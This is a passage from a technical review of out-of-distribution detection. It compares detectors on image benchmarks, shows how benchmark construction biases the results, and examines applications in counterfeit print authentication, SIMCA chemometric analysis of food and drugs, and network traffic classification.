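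The other recent comparisons favour corrected versions of the Mahalanobis distance. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compares detectors across many pre-trained models. The Mahalanobis variants that rescale the feature vectors had the lowest average miss rate, although ViM or the largest raw output did best with a few models. A model's classification accuracy did not predict how well it detected out-of-distribution inputs, and some accurate models missed more of them than less accurate ones.

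In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers, using a new set of near-OOD photographs. A normalised Mahalanobis distance, plain or relative, had the lowest miss rate for six of the eight classifiers, but its advantage over the second-best detector was small, for example 2.1 points with ResNet-50. Even the best detector for each classifier missed between 64.4% and 80.2% of the OOD photographs.

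### Training set size and the choice of outsiders

Rankings can also change when the encoder's architecture stays the same. Raina and Schmah compared scores for digit classifiers trained on 500 to 5,000 images. The table shows AUROCs for the non-Bayesian networks. The class-distance score, described earlier, measures how close an input is to one class and how far it is from the others. The nearest-neighbour score uses the same raw outputs but ignores the classes.

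| Training images | Outsiders | Largest raw output | Nearest neighbours | Class distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Clothing | 0.530 | 0.771 | 0.792 |
| 500 | Typeface letters | 0.443 | 0.904 | 0.829 |
| 5,000 | Clothing | 0.834 | 0.892 | 0.953 |
| 5,000 | Typeface letters | 0.790 | 0.919 | 0.906 |

The class distances were better at detecting clothing, and their advantage grew from 2 points to 6 with more training data. Plain nearest neighbours were better at detecting letters, especially with 500 images. The comparison on letters with 5,000 images is less certain because the AUROC of 0.906 and its miss rate are identical to the nearest-neighbour results for 1,000 images, so they may be a copying error.

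With 500 training images, nearest neighbours had a higher AUROC than class distances (0.860 against 0.849), averaged over four out-of-distribution sets. With 1,000 images, class distances had the higher average (0.870 against 0.854). The 500 images include only 50 examples of each digit, which may be too few to describe a class well.

The largest raw output was far less stable. With 500 training images, it had an AUROC of 0.056 on Omniglot characters, so the network nearly always gave the characters a larger output than real digits. Averaging the outputs of a Bayesian network raised this to 0.999. This Bayesian version was also the best overall method on CIFAR-10 photographs, while the Bayesian version of the class distances was best on digits.

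Jaziri and colleagues show how much detection scores on ImageNet depend on the choice of out-of-distribution test sets. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-O, energy had an AUROC of 0.506, ViM 0.545 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.640. DISC, their diffusion detector, which uses no labels, reached 0.740. On OpenOOD's far-OOD sets, by contrast, energy reached 0.895 and ViM 0.927.

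The two benchmarks test different tasks. ImageNet-C contains blurred, noisy and otherwise altered photographs of known classes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs of known classes that classifiers tend to get wrong. Jaziri and colleagues count both as out-of-distribution. In OpenOOD's tests of changed appearance, ImageNet-C is in-distribution, so a detector that rejected those images would score lower. DISC's result is evidence that a diffusion model can detect altered images, but not that it is better at finding new classes.

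The ranking changed again on CIFAR-10, where the out-of-distribution inputs included altered and mirrored photographs, butterflies and MNIST digits. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.842, DISC and ordinary confidence both had 0.826, and an earlier diffusion detector that did not use labels had 0.753.

### Known classes among the test outsiders

A benchmark usually takes its out-of-distribution images from another dataset and removes the classes whose names match a known class. The remaining images can still include many that a detector should accept.

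Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give examples from Places365, a collection of scenes, and ImageNet. A scene classifier labels an ImageNet picture of an alp as "mountain" and one of a mountain tent as "campsite". Both labels are reasonable, but a benchmark that matches classes by name would treat the images as out-of-distribution (OOD) and count accepting them as an error. Recalcati and colleagues instead sorted the ImageNet classes by meaning into known, near-OOD and far-OOD. The ranking of detectors changed with the benchmark, and confidence-based scores could outperform other methods on near-OOD images.

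A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a share c of the supposed outsiders really belong to known classes, and the detector accepts them as often as other known inputs. If its true miss rate is m, the measured FPR95 is

(1 − c)m + 0.95c

If a fifth of the supposed outsiders actually belong to known classes (c = 0.2), even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of 19%. Its AUROC would be 1 − c/2, or 0.9, because the mislabelled images would rank above real known images only half the time. The measured difference between two detectors' miss rates would shrink by a fifth. A detector could also improve its measured result by rejecting known classes that are common among the supposed outsiders.

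OpenOOD removes images of in-distribution classes from its out-of-distribution test sets where it can. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. Every image in NINCO was checked for the same reason, after in-distribution classes were found in samples from the out-of-distribution sets of the older ImageNet benchmarks.

Even people find it difficult to check whether an image falls outside ImageNet's classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues began with 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. The earlier annotators had marked 474 of them as definitely outside ImageNet. A second team examined each image using image searches and lists of similar classes. It found that 197 of the 474, or 42%, contained an ImageNet class, and it could confirm only 205 as outside ImageNet.

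The same team also found the opposite problem, outsiders among the known data. They confirmed 655, about 1.3% of the 50,000 validation images that most ImageNet benchmarks use as in-distribution examples. A detector that recognised all of them would fill about a quarter of the 5% of "known" images that it may reject at the FPR95 threshold. To stay within 5%, it would need a looser threshold, which would let more test outsiders through.

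### Outsiders that differ in style

Out-of-distribution inputs can also be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to their class. Zhang and colleagues excluded two widely used test sets, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because resizing had left visible artefacts that made detection trivial. Older results on these sets, including some in earlier sections, may therefore overstate how well detectors recognise new classes.

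Datasets from different sources often differ in resolution, colour or framing as well as content. Recalcati and colleagues reviewed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found that 87% used CIFAR-10 and 57% used SVHN. CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles differ so much in style from SVHN's images of house numbers that success on this pair is weak evidence that a method can tell a known kind of bird from a new one. OpenOOD's near-OOD sets reduce the problem by including images from the same source as the known data. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of small images.

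Selecting difficult out-of-distribution images introduces a different bias. ImageNet-O consists of images from outside the known classes that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. This puts detection by ordinary classifier confidence at a disadvantage, especially when the classifier is similar to ResNet-50, and makes methods that use other information look better. In Ding and colleagues' test with ViT, ordinary confidence had an AUROC of 0.819 on ImageNet-O, while the class-conditional diffusion model had 0.932. Part of that gap may come from how the images were chosen.

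The 655 out-of-distribution images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found have no such difference in source, because they went through the same collection process as the known images. This may be one reason they are so hard to detect. Every detector in the study, including those based on models that match images with text, missed at least 51% of them. The sample is unusual, though, because these images are in ImageNet only because the original labellers mistook them for known classes, and 55% show a close relative of the labelled class, such as another breed or species. The sample is also small, so each miss rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, roughly the size of the best detectors' lead over the next best.

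## Evidence from applications: authentication, chemical analysis and network traffic

Class models suit telling genuine products from fakes because a manufacturer can collect plenty of genuine examples but can't sample forgeries that nobody has made yet. Chemists have used such models since the 1970s, often to check food and drugs. Network operators have a similar problem, because new applications and malware keep appearing in the traffic their classifiers must label.

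### Genuine and counterfeit prints

Unlike most of the image experiments, Atoki and colleagues' study of printed copy detection patterns sets one threshold on genuine prints alone and then reports both error rates on new prints.

The dataset contains 720 digital templates, each printed on two HP Indigo machines, the 5500 and the 7600. To make the counterfeits, its creators estimated the template from each genuine print and printed the estimate on both machines. The resulting 4,320 prints include two classes of genuine print and four kinds of counterfeit. Atoki and colleagues trained one diffusion model, conditioned on the printer, on the genuine prints of 504 templates. They used 72 other templates to set the threshold and the remaining 144 for the test.

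The detector infers the printer, then scores the print by its error on the hidden squares of the template. The threshold is the mean plus one standard deviation of the errors on genuine validation prints. If those errors were normally distributed, the detector would reject 15.9% of genuine prints.

The paper uses "miss" for a rejected genuine print, but in the table a rejected genuine print is a "false alarm" and a "miss" is an accepted counterfeit. The three baselines use the same threshold rule. One predicts what the print should look like, another uses a statistical model of printing, and the third is an energy-based model, a network trained to give genuine prints low scores.

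| Method | False alarms, 5500 | False alarms, 7600 | Misses, copies of 5500 prints | Misses, copies of 7600 prints | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0% | 2.1% | 0.975 |
| Predicted print | 4.9% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.962 |
| Statistical model | 0.7% | 41.7% | 53.1% | 0% | 0.886 |
| Energy-based model | 0% | 34.0% | 100% | 0% | 0.746 |

Overall, the diffusion model wrongly rejected 29 of 288 genuine prints (10.1%) and accepted 6 of 576 counterfeits (1.0%). The best baseline, which predicts the print, wrongly rejected 14.9% of genuine prints and accepted 6.3% of counterfeits. Its AUROC was only slightly lower, and the 95% intervals overlap (0.959 to 0.988 for the diffusion model and 0.952 to 0.972 for the baseline). The average of the two error rates differs more clearly (5.5% against 10.6%), but it also depends on the threshold, which was set using one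 standard deviation.

The energy-based model is the most instructive failure. It accepted every genuine print from the 5500 and every copy of one. It also rejected every copy of a 7600 print, along with a third of the genuine ones. This would happen if the scores fell into four separate bands, from lowest to highest:

1. Genuine 5500 prints
2. Copies of 5500 prints
3. Genuine 7600 prints
4. Copies of 7600 prints

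A threshold inside the third band would produce exactly these errors. The bands would also give an AUROC of 0.75, close to the measured 0.746, because the copies score higher in three of the four pairings of a copy band with a genuine band. With a separate threshold for each printer, a detector with these bands would make almost no mistakes. Consistent with this, Atoki and colleagues found that the energy-based and statistical models separated genuine prints from copies well within each printer.

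They require comparable scores because they want one rule that works for every machine. A manufacturer that records which machine printed each label could instead set a separate threshold for each machine. Without that record, the detector must infer the printer. The diffusion model identified it correctly for 93.1% of genuine prints from the 5500 and 88.9% of those from the 7600. It also matched between 82% and 94% of each kind of counterfeit to the printer of the original, even when the forger had reprinted it on the other machine, which supports the assumption that a copy keeps traces of its source.

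Even the diffusion model's scores were not fully comparable, because its false alarm rate was almost nine times as high on the 5500. If a factory moved all its production to that machine, its overall false alarm rate would rise from 10.1% to 18.0%.

Hiding parts of the template made a modest difference. When the whole template was visible, the AUROC was 0.968, with 13.5% false alarms and 0.5% misses. Hiding one set of squares but skipping the complementary second pass gave 6.3% false alarms and 9.9% misses.

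Atoki and colleagues argue that a few false alarms are acceptable because a second check can clear them. But if one print in 1,000 were fake, only about one in 100 rejected prints would be fake.

The test covers two printers and 144 templates per class, and every counterfeit is a reprint of a genuine print in the dataset, made on one of the same two printers. So the test doesn't show how well the detector would work on counterfeits made with different equipment. Atoki and colleagues plan to test more printers and scanners.

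### One principal-component model per substance

The standard class model in chemistry is SIMCA, short for soft independent modelling of class analogy, which Svante Wold developed in 1976. The usual input is a spectrum, a list of how strongly a sample absorbs or scatters light at hundreds of wavelengths. Strani, Cocchi and colleagues (2025), in *One class classification (class modelling)*, describe the method, which fits each class separately:

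1. Subtract the class's mean spectrum and find the A directions in which its spectra vary most. These are the principal components, and they form the columns of a matrix P.
2. For a new spectrum x, with the same mean subtracted, measure how unusual its position is along those directions: T² = xᵀPΛ⁻¹Pᵀx, where Λ holds the variance of the class along each direction.
3. Measure the part of x that those directions cannot reproduce: Q = ‖x − PPᵀx‖².
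4. Compare T² and Q with limits derived from the class's own samples, usually chosen to accept about 95% of them.

T² is a Mahalanobis distance, and Q is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder with only linear layers. SIMCA therefore combines two of the measures of fit that later detectors use separately. One common version rejects a sample if

(Q / Q_lim)² + (T² / T²_lim)² > 2

A spectrum at both limits is just accepted. If T² is zero, Q can exceed its own limit by up to 41%.

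Because each class has its own test, several classes may accept a sample, or none may. Some chemists instead assign each sample to the closest class. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) glossary entry *soft independent modelling of class analogy* assigns an unknown sample to the class with the lowest residual variance and doesn't mention rejection. *Authentication of Maltese Pork Meat Unveiling Insights Through ATR-FTIR and Chemometric Analysis* uses the same rule for its labels but also plots the distances to show ambiguous samples and outliers.

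In *Class-modelling in food analytical chemistry*, Oliveri objects that assigning each sample to the closest class turns SIMCA into an ordinary classifier. Every sample gets exactly one label, and that label depends on which other classes the chemist modelled. Adding a threshold lets the method reject samples again, but it still doesn't show when a sample fits two classes.

### Rigorous and compliant tuning

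SIMCA's main setting is A, the number of components. Chemists disagree about whether to choose it using samples from outside the class. In the "rigorous" approach, they use only samples from the target class and pick the largest A whose acceptance rate is closest to the intended rate, such as 95%. In the "compliant" approach, they also use samples from other classes and pick the A that best balances false alarms and misses. Machine-learning researchers face the same choice when they decide whether to tune a detector on out-of-distribution examples.

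Oliveri defends the rigorous approach because fakes don't form a class. A chemist can properly sample olive oil from one protected region, but not all the other oils in the world. A boundary fitted to a few of those other oils depends on which ones were chosen, a problem avoided by basing the boundary on the target class. Pires Schneider, Malegori and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling power-based variable selection for rigorous one-class classification with SIMCA*, extend the principle to the choice of wavelengths. One criterion is the share of a wavelength's variation within the class that the model's components explain. On edible oils and green tea, models using only the selected wavelengths performed as well as or better than models using all of them.

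*Different strategies for class model optimization. A comparative study* (2020) compares rigorous and compliant tuning on several real datasets. Both could work well, rigorous tuning with a limit fixed in advance and compliant tuning with an optimised limit. But unrepresentative outside samples could bias the compliant models, so the paper describes rigorous tuning as safer.

Strani and colleagues found that the two are about equally common in practice. They also found that many papers don't report how they chose A, or chose it using the final test samples. The published error rates may then be too low, as with detectors tuned on the same outsiders used to test them.

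### Parmigiano and antimalarial tablets

A study of cheese shows how rigorous tuning can go wrong. In *Preliminary Assessment of Parmigiano Reggiano Authenticity by Handheld Raman Spectroscopy*, Li Vigni, Durante and colleagues (2020) measured grated cheese through its sealed bag. They fitted a SIMCA model to 80 genuine samples and tested it on 20 others, ten genuine and ten from competitors, whose origin the producers' consortium had kept secret.

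Choosing the number of components, A, to minimize false alarms in cross-validation gave a two-component model that accepted too many of the competitors' cheeses. After the consortium revealed the origins, Li Vigni and colleagues used five of the competitors' samples for compliant tuning, which gave a five-component model. The paper reports 100% sensitivity and specificity on the test set, meaning no false alarms and no misses.

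The false alarm rate was a poor guide to the number of components because a chemist can set limits that accept 95% of genuine samples with almost any number. With too few components, Q includes ordinary variation between genuine cheeses, so its limit must be wide, which lets other cheeses pass as genuine.

The reconstruction error in cross-validation, which also uses only genuine samples, was a better guide and pointed to four or five components. Li Vigni and colleagues suggest using it when no outside samples are available, but they did so after seeing which models worked on the competitors' cheeses, so the suggestion needs confirming on other data.

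The perfect result is also uncertain because the test included at most ten competitors' samples. With all ten, a detector with a true miss rate of 26% would still have about a 5% chance of missing none of them. With only five, a detector with a true miss rate of 45% would have the same chance.

*Detection of Falsified Antimalarial Sulfadoxine-Pyrimethamine and Dihydroartemisinin-Piperaquine Drugs* (Yabré, Sakira and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a detector with several classes. The researchers bought tablets in Burkina Faso, scanned them with a handheld infrared device costing less than €1,000, and fitted a SIMCA model to each of six brands. Each model accepted its own brand and rejected the others without error, even those with the same active ingredients, and all six rejected the falsified tablets.

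One falsified batch came from a licensed drugstore and looked much like the real product, so the scanner detected a fake that visual inspection had missed. But the fakes were chemically very different from the real product, with none of the expected active ingredients. The study doesn't test falsified tablets with a reduced dose.

The small number of batches is a more serious limit. For two brands, Yabré and colleagues trained on three batches and tested on two others. They had only two batches of each of the other four brands, so they trained and tested on different tablets from the same batches. If tablets vary more between batches than within them, testing on the same batches will understate the false alarm rate on new ones.

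A newer version of SIMCA also made no errors on the two brands with more batches. This version fits a chi-squared distribution to each distance and calculates the limits from it. The limits correspond to nominal false alarm rates of one in a million for one brand and one in ten million for the other. Each model was based on 30 tablets, too few to confirm rates anywhere near that low. The limits were probably set so loosely because stricter ones would have rejected genuine tablets from new batches. The loose limits caused no errors in this test because the fakes and the other brands were far enough away to fall outside them.

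A rejection doesn't identify the fraud either, so *Novel Analytical Workflow for Tracing Synthetic Caffeine Adulteration in Amazonian Guaraná* describes rejected samples as unlike the genuine product rather than automatically calling them adulterated.

### Unknown applications in network traffic

A network classifier labels flows, the sequences of packets exchanged in a connection. Because encryption hides the content, the classifier relies on details such as packet sizes and timing. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, trained a neural network on such data, left three applications out of training and compared four scores on the same features. Two of the scores use a separate description of each class.

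| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 0.855 | 55.9% |
| Energy | 0.896 | 36.1% |
| Angle to the closest class centre | 0.929 | 35.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance to the closest class | 0.935 | 32.8% |

The miss rates had a standard deviation of 10 to 12 percentage points across 15 training runs. The Mahalanobis distance's lead over ordinary confidence is therefore convincing, but its lead over energy could be chance. All the runs left out the same three applications, so the results could differ for other applications.

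Training the encoder to separate the classes made detection worse. When Sharma and colleagues removed the parts of the training objective that encouraged this separation, the miss rate of the class-centre score fell from 34.1% to 25.2%. They suggest that spreading the classes widely through the feature space leaves less empty space for unfamiliar inputs. They compared only five versions of the encoder, so this explanation is tentative.

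Their main result is about how researchers divide data into training and test sets. One of their datasets has 75 recordings, each of a single application. When they divided the flows at random, the classifier's average F-measure was 0.992. When they kept all the flows from each recording together in either the training or the test set, it fell to 0.567. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the recordings, and a simple decision tree given only the recording's identifier scored 0.983 on the random split.

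The other dataset was a month of traffic from a national network. Keeping each day's flows together when splitting the data made no difference, but testing on servers absent from training lowered the score from 0.780 to 0.588. So the right way to split a dataset depends on how it was collected.

Sharma and colleagues measured classification rather than false alarms, but calibration has the same weakness. If the calibration flows come from the same recordings as the training flows, their OOD scores may be lower than those of flows from a new recording, which would make the threshold too strict for ordinary new traffic. Testing on tablets from the same batches as the training tablets carries the same risk.

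New attacks may also be harder to detect than new applications. *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (2023) points out that attacks do not always look clearly out-of-distribution, whereas pictures of new kinds of objects usually do.

### Choosing how much traffic to reject

Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025), in *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, studied the rejection rate, the share of all traffic, known and unknown, that a detector rejects. They used two detectors, ODIN and GradBP, and no class models. GradBP measures how strongly a training step on the input would change the network. One task was to separate malware from harmless traffic, with other families of malware as the outsiders. The other was to recognise eight kinds of ordinary traffic, with different applications as the outsiders. Each cell in the table gives the share of outsiders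 caught, followed by the false alarm rate.

| Task and detector | 10% rejected | 30% rejected | 50% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, ODIN | 31% / 3% | 66% / 18% | 75% / 41% |
| Malware, GradBP | 30% / 3% | 82% / 12% | 98% / 33% |
| Applications, ODIN | 21% / 7% | 70% / 20% | 92% / 39% |
| Applications, GradBP | 20% / 7% | 59% / 22% | 84% / 41% |

According to the conference's abstract page, going from 10% to 30% increases detection by up to 60% and false alarms by less than 10%. The paper's own tables show a smaller increase in detection, of 35 to 52 percentage points, and a larger increase in false alarms, of 9 to 15 points.

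The best detector also changed with the task and the rejection rate. GradBP and ODIN performed almost equally at a 10% rejection rate, but at 30% and 50%, GradBP was better on malware and ODIN was better on applications. ODIN's mistakes on malware were especially serious because the classifier labelled 659 of the 661 out-of-distribution inputs that ODIN missed as harmless.

An operator can measure the rejection rate without knowing which inputs are outsiders, which makes it useful for planning how many cases people will have to review. But it is a mixture of two different things. If π is the share of outsiders,

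rejection rate = π × (share of outsiders caught) + (1 − π) × (false alarm rate)

By this formula, outsiders made up about a quarter of the malware test and a fifth of the application test. On a network where outsiders make up 1% of traffic, a detector that rejects 30% of all traffic must reject at least 29% of known traffic. An operator who copied the 30% setting from Meiri and colleagues' test would therefore get a higher false-alarm rate than the 12% to 22% in the table. A threshold set on known traffic alone avoids this problem.

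### False alarms over months of use

None of these studies reports a detector's false alarm rate over time in everyday use, and none concerns a medical system. Their test data mostly come from the same collection effort as their training data, so the studies provide little evidence of how long a threshold stays valid.

There are some signs that a model fitted to in-distribution data could become outdated quickly. Li Vigni and colleagues measured their cheeses on two days and had to realign the spectra because they had shifted in between. A separate model for estimating the cheese's rind content made systematic errors on the second day's samples when trained only on the first day's. They tried to correct this by adding six samples from the second day to the training data.

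Sharma and colleagues looked for drift in network traffic and found none. They trained on the earliest 70% of the four-week dataset and tested day by day on the rest, and the average F-measure rose from 0.768 to 0.791. They withdrew their claim that the method resists drift, because a few weeks are too short to test it. On their other dataset, whose recordings span five months, an older classifier scored 0.996 on a random split but 0.255 when trained on earlier recordings and tested on later ones. Much of that drop may come from the change of recordings and application versions, since the split by time separated those as well.

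False alarms would be fairly easy to measure in use. If outsiders are rare, an inspector only needs to check a random sample of the rejected inputs and count how many belong to known classes. Suppose a detector normally rejects 500 of 10,000 items a month and the number rises to 800. The count alone doesn't show whether the cause is more fakes or a worn printer, but checking 100 of the rejected items usually would. Misses are much harder to measure because they are hidden among the accepted items. If one accepted item in 10,000 is fake, an inspector would have to check about 10,000 to find one.
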